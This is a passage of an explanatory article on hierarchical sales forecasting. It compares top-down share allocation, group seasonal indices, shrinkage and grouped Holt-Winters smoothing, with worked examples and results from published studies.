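A fixed share usually becomes less accurate further ahead. *Machine learning applications in time series hierarchical forecasting* (2019) warns that forecasts from static shares can become biased over the forecast horizon. If the green tea keeps gaining two points a quarter, its share will be 16% next autumn. A share fixed at 10% will then make the green tea's forecast 60 packets too low, even if the forecast of the total is perfect.

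### Bias from fixed shares

A forecast is unbiased if its errors average out to zero. Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series*, show why fixed shares can bias the unit forecasts even when the forecast of the total is unbiased. They write each method as

$$\tilde y=SP\hat y$$

where $\hat y$ contains the separate forecasts of all the units and totals, the matrix $P$ turns them into unit forecasts, and $S$ adds the units back up. If the separate forecasts are unbiased, the final ones are too provided that $SPS=S$. Bottom-up forecasting satisfies this condition. Top-down forecasting does not, whatever fixed shares it uses.

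To see why, suppose two units have average future sales of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. An unbiased forecast of their total averages $\beta_1+\beta_2$, so the first unit's forecast averages $p_1(\beta_1+\beta_2)$. For the method to be unbiased in general, this would have to equal $\beta_1$ for every pair of averages, which is impossible with a single $p_1$. In the tea example, an unbiased total forecast of 1,000 packets gives the green tea 100 packets, when its forecast should average 120.

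The algebra shows that no fixed share works for all possible values of the units' true averages, but a share of 10% is exactly right for a unit whose expected sales are 10% of the total. Hyndman and colleagues' conclusion that top-down forecasts can never be unbiased is therefore a little too strong.

Forecast shares reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the ratio of two unbiased forecasts is generally biased. Suppose a unit should average 100 items and its separate forecast is equally likely to be 50 or 150, while the forecast for the rest of the cluster is always 900. The unit's share is then either 5.26% or 14.29%, averaging 9.77%. If the cluster's total is 1,000, the unit gets 97.7 items on average instead of 100. This bias of 2.3 is small compared with both the bias of 20 in the green tea example and the noise in the forecast.

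A biased method can still be more accurate if it is less noisy. *Dirichlet Proportions Model for Hierarchically Coherent Probabilistic Forecasting* (Das, Kong and colleagues, 2022) compares bottom-up and top-down forecasting in a simplified setting. The total depends on $d$ predictors through a linear regression, and each of $K$ units gets a share that fluctuates at random around a fixed average. Bottom-up fits a regression to every unit, so the fluctuations disturb all $d$ coefficients in every regression. Top-down fits one regression to the total and averages each unit's shares over the whole history. The paper proves that bottom-up's excess error, the error added by having to estimate the model, can be larger than top-down's by a factor that grows in proportion to the smaller of $K$ and $d$. With 100 units, ten predictors, 111 observations and shares that fluctuate very strongly, bottom-up's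 excess error is more than eight times as large according to the paper's formulas.

If the shares don't fluctuate at all, the same formulas give both strategies the same error, so the advantage of top-down here comes entirely from averaging out shares that fluctuate around a stable mean. Das and colleagues assume that the shares have no trend and that every unit responds to the predictors in the same way apart from its size, which rules out a product like the green tea. Their theorem is therefore compatible with the argument that top-down forecasts are biased when shares drift.

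### Tests of fixed and forecast shares

The classic study of how to set shares is *Disaggregation methods to expedite product line forecasting* (1990), by Gross and Sohl. They wanted to reduce the work of forecasting product lines whose items are independent but closely related. According to *Hierarchical forecast reconciliation with machine learning* (2020), they examined 21 ways of dividing the total. OTexts reports that two simple methods performed well, and these became the most common. One averages an item's past shares of the total, and the other divides the item's past average by the total's past average. Gross and Sohl also looked for product line characteristics that a forecaster could use to decide when division is worthwhile and which method to use.

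But a later paper, *A machine learning approach for forecasting hierarchical time series* (2020), says that using historical shares usually does worse than bottom-up forecasting at lower levels, including the individual units, because it ignores changes in the shares over time.

Athanasopoulos, Ahmed and Hyndman (2009) proposed forecast shares as a remedy in *Hierarchical forecasts for Australian domestic tourism*. They compared forecast shares with two kinds of historical share, bottom-up forecasting, and an early form of reconciliation called optimal combination. Forecast shares and optimal combination performed best. According to OTexts, forecast shares also tend to beat the other top-down methods, and the software it describes uses them by default.

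Hyndman and colleagues used the same kind of data to compare historical shares with bottom-up and optimal combination. The units were 56 quarterly series of nights spent away from home, divided by purpose of travel, state, and whether the visitors stayed in the capital city. The table gives the average percentage error over forecasts from one to eight quarters ahead.

| Level | Historical shares | Bottom-up | Optimal combination |
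|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 6.7% | 6.9% | 6.7% |
| Purpose of travel | 16.2% | 12.6% | 12.2% |
| States | 41.1% | 31.0% | 32.8% |
| Capital city or elsewhere | 50.5% | 41.7% | 45.2% |

Top-down was competitive only for the national total, where it doesn't use shares. Hyndman and colleagues attribute the success of bottom-up to strong trends and seasonal patterns even in the smallest series, and expect it to do worse on noisier data. Seasonality probably also hurt the forecasts based on historical shares, since a fixed share gives every destination, ski or beach, the national seasonal pattern. A forecaster could instead calculate a separate share for each quarter of the year, but each share would then be based on only a quarter of the data.

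In a simulation by Hyndman and colleagues, historical shares did far worse than bottom-up forecasting. The mean absolute error for one of the eight units was 137 with historical shares and 11.5 with bottom-up. This was a very severe test because the simulated series wandered without a fixed average, and some had trends that wandered too, so shares from 90 past periods were a poor guide to the next ten. The shares of most retailers' products are probably much more stable.

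### Does correlation favour top-down?

Researchers have disagreed about whether top-down works better when units' sales rise and fall together or when they move in opposite directions. Schwarzkopf, Tersine and Morris favoured negative correlation in *Top-down versus bottom-up forecasting strategies* (1988), because positively correlated units make the total more variable. Duncan, Gorr and Szczypula argued in 1998 that similar series should correlate positively, and that this makes the estimates more precise.

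Chen and Boylan, in *The effect of correlation between demands on hierarchical forecasting*, trace the dispute to two different questions. The first is whether the units follow the same model, and positive correlation can be a sign that they do. The second is how much noise remains in the total when they do, and negative correlation leaves less.

Using a cluster's total reduces noise most when its members' errors are negatively correlated. If two units of the same size each have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their sum is $200(1+\rho)$. Dividing the sum equally leaves each unit with noise that has a standard deviation of 2.2 when the correlation is −0.9, 7.1 when it is zero, and 9.7 when it is 0.9.

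It also matters whether the forecaster correlates sales or the random errors around their seasonal pattern. Two ice creams with the same summer peak have strongly correlated sales. But if customers buy one instead of the other, the errors are negatively correlated, which makes the total less noisy, and the pair satisfies both sides of the dispute. Chen and Boylan warn that sales can also correlate merely because both series have a trend, so the forecaster should check by other means whether the units follow the same model before looking at correlations.

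Chen and Boylan simulated quarterly sales to compare a seasonal pattern estimated from a group of units with one estimated from each unit alone. Each unit kept its own level rather than receiving a share of a total. With two units and seasonal effects that multiplied the level, the unit's own pattern was never best when the correlation between the units was negative. It was best for 1% of series at zero correlation, 30% at 0.6 and 49% at 0.9. In groups of 4 to 64 units, it was never best. These results are a good measure of the effect of noise, but they can't show how much difference between units would cancel the benefit of using the group's pattern, because the true seasonal patterns within each group were identical.

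Other studies mostly fit this account. Hyndman and colleagues report that Dangerfield and Morris (1992) paired real series from a forecasting competition and found bottom-up forecasting more accurate, especially for highly correlated pairs. When Hyndman and colleagues tried negative and mixed correlations in their own simulation, the results hardly changed. The units in that simulation followed different models, and such differences can easily outweigh any reduction in noise.

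Some studies of correlation consider only forecasts of the total. Rostami Tabar (2015) explains that this is a different problem, because top-down then means forecasting the total directly without dividing it. In simulations, Viswanathan, Widiarta and Piplani (2008), in *Evaluation of hierarchical forecasting for substitutable products*, found that top-down consistently forecast the total better when customers could switch between products. Widiarta, Viswanathan and Piplani (2009) found little difference between the strategies when correlation was small or moderate. Neither result implies that the shares of the individual products would be accurate.

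### New products, old products and zeros

Top-down forecasting is attractive when products change but the product line continues. The software company Forecast Pro gives the example of a printer maker that has replaced two models with two new ones. The new printers' histories are too short to estimate a seasonal pattern, but the line has a long history.

Shares should be calculated only from sales since the latest change in the product line. Suppose the line sells 100 printers a month, and two new models replaced the old ones two months ago, selling 60 and 40 a month since. Shares over the past year would give 83% of next month's forecast to printers that are no longer for sale. Setting the old models' shares to zero and scaling up the others gives the new models the correct 60% and 40%, but only because they were launched together. If the smaller seller had come out a month later, and the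 other had sold all 100 printers in the meantime, the rescaled shares would wrongly be 80% and 20%.

A product that hasn't been launched has no past share, so the forecaster has to use the share of its predecessor or of a similar product. Giving the new product a share lowers the other members' forecasts. This is reasonable if it will take customers from them, but if it will bring in new customers, the forecaster also has to raise the total forecast.

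The software company SAS (2016) gives examples of how automatic models of single products fail. For a short series, the model gave too much weight to the latest sales, and its forecasts were too high for the whole test period. For a highly seasonal product, the model learned the selling season but failed to forecast zero sales outside it. Giving each product a fixed share of the cluster's forecast doesn't solve this seasonal problem unless the whole cluster stops selling at the same time. For example, garden chairs that make up 5% of a store's yearly sales would also get 5% of its December forecast.

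Zeros also make it harder to measure a share. A product that sells once every ten weeks on average has a 67% chance of selling nothing in any four-week window. If its share is measured over that window, its forecast is then zero, however much the cluster's total rises. Using a year of data usually avoids this but is slow to reflect changes. Averaging past shares has a further problem, because shares can't be calculated for a week in which the whole cluster sold nothing.

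Even with the right share, the forecast for such a product is 0.1 items a week, but a retailer can only order whole items. *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* therefore treats the divided forecast as the mean of a probability distribution for counts. With a Poisson distribution, for example, a mean of 0.1 gives a 9.5% chance of selling at least one item in a week, which a retailer can use to decide whether to keep one in stock.

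### Learning shares and forecasting their distribution

Das and colleagues replace historical shares with a neural network. For each total and its members, the network takes the past shares, the past totals and information such as holidays, and forecasts the future shares. Its output is a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to sets of shares that sum to 1. To make a forecast, the program repeatedly draws a total and a set of shares at random from their predicted distributions and multiplies them. All the totals in the hierarchy use the same network, so a product with a short history benefits from patterns in how other products' shares have changed. Because the Dirichlet formula doesn't work when a share is exactly zero, Das and colleagues add a small constant to the shares during training.

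This approach was compared with a strong neural forecaster that used conventional top-down or bottom-up methods. The table shows total absolute error as a percentage of sales at the lowest level, for Walmart's M5 data and Favorita, a supermarket chain in Ecuador.

| | M5 | Favorita |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional top-down | 34% | 53% |
| Bottom-up | 35% | 39% |
| Learned shares | 32% | 30% |

The harm from poor shares depends on the data. Conventional division did no harm on the Walmart data but greatly reduced accuracy on Favorita's. The networks also differed in other ways, so learned shares may not account for all of the improvement. Each series combined a product's sales across all stores, and so had far fewer zeros than sales in a single store. When Das and colleagues scored whole distributions instead of single numbers, their method's error on M5 was 18% lower than that of its best competitor,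 also a top-down method. On road traffic, their method was slightly less accurate than another neural network.

Zambon, Azzimonti and Corani (2026), in *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down*, draw a whole number for the total and split it at random, using probabilities estimated from past sales. Their method needs no neural network and never assigns a product a fraction of an item. Suppose one product sells an average of one item a day and another sells two, both with independent Poisson sales. If the total for a day is three, a fixed share would always give the first product one item, while the random split gives it none with a probability of 30%, one with 44%, two with 22% and all three with 4%.

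For larger clusters, the method divides the products into two halves, splits the total between them, and repeats this within each half until it reaches single products. A department with 416 products first becomes two groups of 208, then four of 104, and so on. When the method estimates the probabilities, sales from 28 days ago count half as much as today's, so it adapts gradually to changing shares without the abrupt cut-off of a window.

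Zambon and colleagues forecast only 154 M5 series, all at department level or higher, and did not forecast the units directly. The whole calculation took under five minutes on a laptop. They measured accuracy with a scaled loss that covers nine points of the forecast distribution. Their method's loss on the units was 0.272, compared with 0.306 for fixed shares combined with count distributions and 0.312 for using each unit's past sales as its distribution. On Favorita, the corresponding losses were 0.231, 0.242 and 0.238, so fixed shares did slightly worse there than past sales.

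It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from random splitting. Zambon and colleagues tested their method with various components removed, but never removed the extra weight on recent sales. If the fixed shares were calculated from all five years of M5 data, as in the original fixed-share method, many of them were probably out of date. Favorita's history covered only 227 days, so shares had less time to drift, and the improvement over fixed shares was also smaller, at 5% compared with 11% on M5. Allowing for dependence between the products improved the unit forecasts only slightly, by 0.4% on M5 and 2.4% on Favorita.

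The method still assumes that shares are roughly constant apart from slow drift. Like any weighted average of past shares, it would lag behind the green tea's growth. Zambon and colleagues suggest adding trends and seasonality, or forecasting the shares of units whose histories are informative enough, but there is no established rule yet for identifying those units.

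## Sharing a seasonal pattern while each unit keeps its own level

A group seasonal index takes only the seasonal pattern from the cluster, so the forecaster doesn't need each product's past share of the total. If the green tea has lately sold about 120 packets a quarter, and teas in general sell twice as much as usual at Christmas, its Christmas forecast is about 240.

Chen and Boylan explain why seasonality in particular is worth sharing. Similar products can sell in very different quantities, and some grow while others decline, but their seasonal patterns come from the same weather and customs, which change slowly. Seasonality is also harder to estimate from one unit's history than the level, because every month helps estimate the level, while each year supplies only one December for estimating the December effect.

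### Two group seasonal indices

A unit's own seasonal index is its average sales in one season divided by its average sales over the whole year. With $r$ years of data and $q$ seasons in a year, unit $i$'s index for season $h$ is

$$\hat S_{ih}=\frac{\frac{1}{r}\sum_{t=1}^{r}y_{ith}}{\frac{1}{qr}\sum_{t=1}^{r}\sum_{k=1}^{q}y_{itk}}$$

where $y_{ith}$ is the unit's sales in season $h$ of year $t$. In 1974 Dalhart proposed using the simple average of these indices over the $m$ units of a cluster:

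$$\hat S_h^{D}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\hat S_{ih}$$

Withycombe (1989), in *Forecasting with combined seasonal indices*, added up the series and calculated the index of the total. This is the same as averaging the members' indices weighted by their sales.

Suppose a cluster consists of a gift tin of biscuits and a plain packet of the same biscuits.

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Christmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
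| Gift tin, average sales | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Plain packet, average sales | 90 | 90 | 81 | 99 |
| Gift tin, own index | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Plain packet, own index | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Dalhart's index | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.35 |
| Withycombe's index | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.15 |

If the gift tin's level has risen to 20 a quarter, its Christmas forecast is 32 with its own index, 27 with Dalhart's and 23 with Withycombe's. For the plain packet, at a level of 90, the three forecasts are 99, 121.5 and 103.5. Withycombe's index stays close to the plain packet's because the packet makes up nine tenths of sales. If the two products really differ this much, they don't belong in one cluster. But if the difference is due to chance in one or two Christmases, either group index may be better than the products' own.

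Seasonality can also be additive, so that December adds a fixed number of items to sales instead of multiplying them. A unit's own index is then its average for the season minus its overall average, and Dalhart's and Withycombe's methods give the same result. Additive indices are awkward when units differ greatly in size, since an extra 50 items could be a negligible increase for a large shop and an implausible one for a small shop. But the algebra is simpler and makes it clear when sharing helps.

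### When the group index is more accurate

Suppose that sales follow the additive model

$$y_{ith}=\mu_i+S_{ih}+\varepsilon_{ith}$$

where $\mu_i$ is a constant level, the seasonal effects $S_{ih}$ sum to zero over the year, and the noise $\varepsilon_{ith}$ has variance $\sigma_i^2$ and is independent from one period to the next. Chen and Boylan (2007), in *Use of individual and group seasonal indices in subaggregate demand forecasting*, worked out when each kind of index gives the lower mean squared error (MSE) for next year's forecast.

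If the unit uses its own index, the level and the index add up to the average of its past Decembers. The forecast error comes from next December's noise, with variance $\sigma_i^2$, and from the noise in an average of only $r$ observations:

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{own}}=\sigma_i^2\left(1+\frac{1}{r}\right)$$

If it uses the group index, and all units have the same true pattern, the level comes from all $qr$ of the unit's observations and the index comes from every unit's Decembers. Let $\sigma_A^2$ be the variance of the noise in the cluster's total. Dividing the total by $m$ divides this variance by $m^2$, and the MSE is

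$$\text{MSE}_{\text{group}}=\sigma_i^2\left(1+\frac{1}{qr}\right)+\frac{q-1}{qr}\cdot\frac{\sigma_A^2}{m^2}$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{own}}-\text{MSE}_{\text{group}}=\frac{q-1}{qr}\left(\sigma_i^2-\frac{\sigma_A^2}{m^2}\right)$$

The group index is therefore better when $\sigma_i^2>\sigma_A^2/m^2$. The length of the history affects how much the unit gains or loses by using it, but not which index is better.

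For example, four independent units might have noise variances of 100, 100, 100 and 4. The variance of their total is 304, and dividing by 16 gives a threshold of 19. With three years of monthly data, the group index reduces the MSE of each noisy unit from 133.3 to 108.6 but raises that of the quiet unit from 5.3 to 9.9. *Formation of Seasonal Groups and Application of Seasonal Indices* (Boylan, Chen and colleagues, 2014) describes noisy units as borrowing strength from the others and quiet units as borrowing weakness.

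Most of a noisy unit's error comes from next December's noise, which no index can predict. Only 33.3 of the unit's MSE of 133.3 is avoidable, and the group index removes 24.8 of that. The group index helps more when there is less history. It reduces the MSE from 200 to 126 with one year of data, but only from 110 to 103 with ten years.

If all units are independent and equally noisy, they all gain, even in a small cluster. Four units get three quarters of the benefit of an unlimited number, and ten get nine tenths. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Generalised Estimators for Seasonal Forecasting by Combining Grouping with Shrinkage Approaches*, where they simulated quarterly sales with two to four years of history. The group index cut the MSE by 15% with four units and by 20% with 128. Since small clusters do nearly as well as large ones, there is little reason to enlarge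 a cluster with units of doubtful similarity.

Positive correlation between the units' noise raises the threshold. If every pair of units in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the threshold would be 41.5 instead of 19. In a cluster of two, the group index is never worse for the noisier unit, because the threshold can't exceed the larger of the two variances. It can be worse for the quieter unit, and this happens more often as the correlation rises. When Chen and Boylan simulated pairs of units with additive seasonality, the group index was better for 54% of units at zero correlation and for exactly half at 0.6 and 0.9.

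### The rule for multiplicative seasonality

When seasonality multiplies the level, what matters is how noisy a unit is relative to its size. With identical patterns and independent noise, Withycombe's index beats the unit's own when

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\mu_i^2}>\frac{\sigma_A^2}{\mu_A^2}$$

where $\mu_A$ is the level of the cluster's total. For Dalhart's index, the condition is

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\mu_i^2}>\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\mu_j^2}$$

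In the earlier example, shops sell 10, 100 and 1,000 items a week and the noise variance equals the level, so their relative variances are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The threshold for Withycombe's index is 0.0009, so all three shops gain, though the largest gains almost nothing. The threshold for Dalhart's index is 0.0123, so only the smallest shop gains. A simple average gives the smallest shop's noisy index the same weight as the largest shop's more precise one.

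The result is different if the noise grows in proportion to sales, as it might when promotions or the weather cause most of it. If the standard deviation is 20% of the level in every shop, all three indices are equally precise and a simple average is the best way to combine them. The threshold is then 0.013 for Dalhart's index and 0.033 for Withycombe's, which relies almost entirely on the largest shop. In simulations of intermediate cases by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, Withycombe's index was better when the noise variance grew as the level to the power 1.2, and Dalhart's was better when the power was 1.8.

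### Units with a different pattern

So far the units in a cluster have had the same true pattern. If they don't, the additive formula gains a penalty, the squared gap between the unit's true index and the average true index of the cluster:

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{group}}=\sigma_i^2\left(1+\frac{1}{qr}\right)+\frac{q-1}{qr}\cdot\frac{\sigma_A^2}{m^2}+\left(S_{ih}-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}S_{jh}\right)^2$$

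The group index is now more accurate for a unit only if the squared gap between their indices is smaller than the reduction in noise variance. For a unit of variance 100 in the example, that reduction is $\frac{11}{36}\times(100-19)=24.75$, so the group index is more accurate if the unit's index is within about 5 items of it. The limit is 8.6 items with one year of data and 2.7 with ten. For the quiet unit, the group index is less accurate even if there is no gap.

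The forecaster doesn't know the true indices, so can't check whether the gap is below 5. Even if all four units had the same pattern, a noisy unit's estimated index would typically differ from the group's by 4.6 items after three years. An observed gap of 5 is therefore hardly evidence of a real difference.

Which index forecasts better can also depend on the month. Suppose a noisy unit's December effect is 12 items below the group's, and its effects in the other months are each about 1 item above. Averaged over the year, its MSE is 122 with the group index and 133 with its own, but in December the group index has an MSE of 253. A retailer that makes most of its money in December should compare the two methods on December forecasts, although this leaves only one test a year.

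### Grouping units by their seasonal indices

The penalty suggests how to form the clusters. Added up over all units and seasons, it is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \sum_{i\in C_k}\ \sum_{h=1}^{q}\left(S_{ih}-\bar S_h^{(k)}\right)^2$$

where $C_k$ is the $k$-th of the $K$ clusters and $\bar S_h^{(k)}$ is its average index for season $h$. This is exactly what k-means tries to minimise if each unit is a point whose coordinates are its seasonal indices. Boylan and colleagues therefore recommend k-means, since the same squared error then guides both the grouping and the choice of index. They contrast it with the work of Bunn and Vassilopoulos (1993), who used average linkage, a method that merges the clusters with the smallest average distance between their members. It produced distinct groups, but there was no theoretical reason for choosing it.

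The argument for k-means is not quite complete, because grouping also affects the noise in the group indices. Boylan and colleagues treat this part of the error as fixed. However, if the units are independent, it adds up to

$$\frac{q-1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_k$$

where $v_k$ is the average noise variance of the units in cluster $k$. For a given number of clusters, this is constant only if all units are equally noisy. If the forecaster divides the four units above into two clusters, leaving the quiet unit by itself gives a sum of $100+4=104$, while pairing it with a noisy unit gives $100+52=152$. Ordinary k-means ignores this difference.

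The same expression shows how much each extra cluster adds to the total squared error. With three years of monthly data and a noise variance of 100 for every unit, the increase is 367, so an extra cluster is worth adding only if it reduces the sum of squared gaps by more than that. But this calculation also needs the true indices. K-means uses estimated indices, and it can reduce their squared gaps by grouping units according to noise, as it did with the 100 identical shops described earlier.

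For multiplicative seasonality, the same distance applies if the cluster will use Dalhart's index and the forecaster measures errors relative to each unit's level. It doesn't apply to Withycombe's index, because that index gives larger units more weight and k-means would measure the units' distances from the wrong centre.

Ideally the forecaster would choose the clusters and decide which units should use the group index at the same time. This is a hard optimisation problem, so Boylan and colleagues propose forming the clusters first and then giving each unit whichever index has the lower expected MSE. A low-noise unit that keeps its own index still contributes to the group index, because its data are the most precise in the cluster.

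### Tests on real products

Dalhart simulated 100 products with two years of monthly data, and his index gave a lower average absolute error than the products' own indices. Withycombe used real sales of 29 products in six product lines from three companies. The group index lowered the total squared error in all six lines, by 2% to 20%, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that it lowered the error for only 17 of the 29 products. Tossing a coin 29 times gives at least 17 heads almost a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that a typical product gains. Total squared error depends mainly on the products with the largest errors, which also gain most from a group index.

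Bunn and Vassilopoulos tested both group indices on 54 retail sales series from five product groups, with 42 observations per series. Both were more accurate than the series' own indices, and Withycombe's was more accurate than Dalhart's. Bunn and Vassilopoulos didn't explain why, but the rule would predict it if the larger sellers had relatively less noise.

Boylan and colleagues ran a more detailed test on five years of monthly sales of 218 lighting products. They compared the manufacturer's seven existing product groups, such as incandescent bulbs and compact fluorescent ones, with seven clusters found by k-means and seven found by average linkage, using Dalhart's index and multiplicative seasonality throughout. They estimated the indices from the first four years and forecast the fifth, updating each product's level every month.

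The table shows the MSE relative to the MSE from using each product's own seasonal indices. Boylan and colleagues averaged the errors geometrically over the products so that the biggest sellers don't dominate. The last two rows use either the group index or the product's own index for each product, whichever forecast it better.

| | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
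| Forecasts per product | 12 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Own index | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Group index, company's groups | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Group index, k-means | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Group index, average linkage | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Better of the two, k-means | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Better of the two, average linkage | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

For forecasts one month ahead, the group index reduced the squared error by almost a fifth, and the choice of grouping made little difference. Boylan and colleagues conclude that a company without suitable groups of its own can safely use statistical ones. Mohammadipour, Boylan and Syntetos (2012) had suggested in *The Application of Product-Group Seasonal Indexes to Individual Products* that other groupings might work better than a company's standard ones, but on these data the other groupings worked only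 about as well.

Average linkage put 209 of the 218 products into one cluster and split the other nine among six tiny ones. Its forecasts were still as accurate as those from the company's groups one month ahead, and nearly as accurate three and six months ahead. So most of the benefit for these products seems to have come from pooling, and very little from finding the right clusters. A single index for all 218 products would have been a useful comparison.

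The results were less favourable to group indices when Boylan and colleagues measured accuracy by sMAPE. One month ahead, the error was 50.4% with the products' own indices, 49.3% with the company's groups and 49.0% with k-means. Nine months ahead, the products' own indices had the lowest error, at 54.7%, compared with 56.7% for the company's groups and 56.2% for k-means. The nine-month forecasts cover only June to September 2003, while the one-month forecasts cover a whole year, so the group indices may have done worse because they were less suitable for those four months, rather than because the forecasts looked further ahead.

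A retailer ordering stock often needs the total over the next few months. The group index improved forecasts of these totals only slightly. For three-month totals, the error was 39.9% with the products' own indices, 39.5% with k-means groups and 39.3% with the company's groups.

The last two rows of the table are weaker evidence for using the group index only where it helps than they appear, because Boylan and colleagues chose each product's index after the outcomes were known. Choosing this way can only lower the squared error. The apparent advantage over using the k-means group index for every product was 4% one month ahead, 7% at three months, 11% at six and 18% at nine. It grew as the number of forecasts per product fell from twelve to four, and with fewer forecasts, luck has more influence on which index looks better.

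Boylan and colleagues also report that the theoretical rule would have picked the right index for a very high percentage of products, in many cases 100%, but they don't give detailed results. Chen and Boylan's earlier simulations are clearer evidence for the rule, since applying it gave better forecasts than using one kind of index for every unit.

### Shrinking the index instead of sharing it

A unit's own index can also be improved without data from other units. Shrinkage multiplies an additive index by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, pulling it towards zero. In a multiplicative model it pulls the index towards 1, which means no seasonality. This introduces some bias but reduces the noise. For an additive index, the value of $\lambda$ with the lowest expected squared error is

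$$\lambda_i=\frac{S_h^2}{S_h^2+\frac{q-1}{qr}\sigma_i^2}$$

$\lambda$ is close to 1 when the seasonal effect is strong or the history is long, and close to 0 when the effect is weak and measured with a lot of noise.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues derive a rule for choosing between this and the group index. If the units have identical patterns, the group index is better when

$$\lambda_i\sigma_i^2>\frac{\sigma_A^2}{m^2}$$

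In the four-unit example, a noisy unit with three years of data and a true December effect of 10 items has $\lambda=0.77$. The left side is 77, above the threshold of 19, so the group index is better. For a month with an effect of only 2 items, $\lambda$ is 0.12 and the left side is 12, so shrinkage is better. The two methods are equally good at an effect of about 2.7 items. The group index is therefore most useful for strong seasonal peaks, and shrinkage for months close to the average.

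This comparison favours shrinkage because it uses the best $\lambda$, which depends on the true seasonal effect that the forecaster is trying to estimate. It also favours the group index because it assumes that all patterns are identical. In the simulations, which made the same assumptions, the group indices were the most accurate, followed by shrinkage and then the units' own indices.

Chen and Boylan (2008), in *Empirical evidence on individual, group and shrinkage seasonal indices*, compared practical versions on the lighting products. Their rule for choosing between a product's own index and a group index produced a lower MSE than published rules for choosing between shrinkage methods, but the two kinds of rule were about equally accurate on sMAPE.

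The methods can also be combined, for example by calculating the group index and then shrinking it. This helps little when the cluster is large, because the group index has little noise left to remove. Even with only the four units above, shrinking the group's December effect of 10 items lowers a noisy unit's MSE only slightly, from 108.6 to 108.3.

The other way is to multiply each unit's index by a separate $\lambda_j$ before averaging. Zhang, Chen and colleagues choose all the $\lambda_j$ together by solving one equation per unit, and they allow values above 1. If the units are independent, the equations give

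$$\lambda_j\propto\frac{1}{\sigma_j^2}$$

Each unit's weight is inversely proportional to its noise variance. In the four-unit example, the quiet unit gets 25 times the weight of each noisy one. Even without overall shrinkage, these weights reduce the noise term from 19 to 3.6. Since that is below 4, the quiet unit now gains slightly too, with its MSE falling from 5.3 to 5.2. Each noisy unit's MSE falls to 103.9. Quiet units lose from an ordinary group index because it gives noisy units too much weight, so sharing doesn't have to hurt them.

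This solution requires estimating the noise variances. It also takes nearly nine tenths of the group index from one unit, so if that unit has an unusual pattern, all the others get it. In the simulations, separate values of $\lambda_j$ were only slightly better than shrinking the group index as a whole.

Both combined methods give every unit in the cluster the same index, so they can't represent real differences between the units' seasonal patterns. In *Comparison of seasonal estimation methods in multi-item short-term forecasting*, Bunn and Vassilopoulos (1999) combined each unit's own index with the group's. One of their methods shrinks the unit's index towards the group's. For example, a shop with an estimated Christmas factor of 1.9 in a cluster with a factor of 1.5 might get 1.7. On retail sales data, their methods did better than the units' own indices and generally better than the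 group indices. Shrinking seems the more natural compromise when the units are similar but not identical, because a shop with strong evidence of its own pattern can keep most of it.

### Patterns that change over time

All these formulas assume that a unit's level and seasonal pattern stay constant. Holt-Winters smoothing allows both to change. It is a form of exponential smoothing that updates a trend and seasonal indices as well as the level. In *Forecasting seasonal demand*, van Donselaar (2003) showed mathematically that Holt-Winters forecasts get worse when demand is relatively more uncertain or when there is less history. Larger assortments and shorter product lives cause both problems.

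Dekker, van Donselaar and Ouwehand (2004), in *How to use aggregation and combined forecasting to improve seasonal demand forecasts*, adapted the method so that the seasonal indices come from the group while each unit keeps its own level and trend. Let $t$ now count individual periods, and let $Y_t$ and $L_t$ be the sales and smoothed level of the cluster's total. If the total supplies the indices, a version with multiplicative seasonality is

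$$\ell_{i,t}=\alpha\frac{y_{i,t}}{s_{t-q}}+(1-\alpha)(\ell_{i,t-1}+b_{i,t-1})$$

$$b_{i,t}=\beta(\ell_{i,t}-\ell_{i,t-1})+(1-\beta)b_{i,t-1}$$

$$s_t=\gamma\frac{Y_t}{L_t}+(1-\gamma)s_{t-q}$$

Here $\ell_{i,t}$ is the unit's level, $b_{i,t}$ is its trend per period, and $s_t$ is the seasonal index shared by the cluster. The fractions $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how quickly each estimate changes. The forecast for $k$ periods ahead, up to one year, is

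$$\hat y_{i,t+k}=(\ell_{i,t}+k\,b_{i,t})\,s_{t+k-q}$$

Suppose a shop has a level of 20 and no trend, the December index is 1.5, and the shop sells 36 items in December. Dividing sales by the index gives 24, so with $\alpha=0.2$ the level rises to 20.8. In the same month the whole cluster sells 1,600 items against a smoothed level of 1,000, so with $\gamma=0.3$ the shared December index rises from 1.5 to 1.53. Ordinary Holt-Winters would have used the shop's own sales and raised the index to 1.57. If those high sales were due to chance, the error could not be corrected until the following December.

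Dekker and colleagues tested their methods on sales data from two Dutch wholesalers. *Cross-Learning with Short Seasonal Time Series* (Chen, Boylan and Svetunkov, 2023) reports that the study included 56 items from three product families. The average reduction in MSE was three times as large as in earlier studies of common seasonal patterns. But Dekker and colleagues also combined forecasts, so sharing the seasonal pattern may not account for all of the reduction. *A state space model for exponential smoothing with group seasonality* (Ouwehand, Hyndman and colleagues, 2007) later gave the method an explicit statistical model, in which each series has its own level and trend but all share a seasonal pattern, and used simulations to find when the method beats ordinary Holt-Winters.

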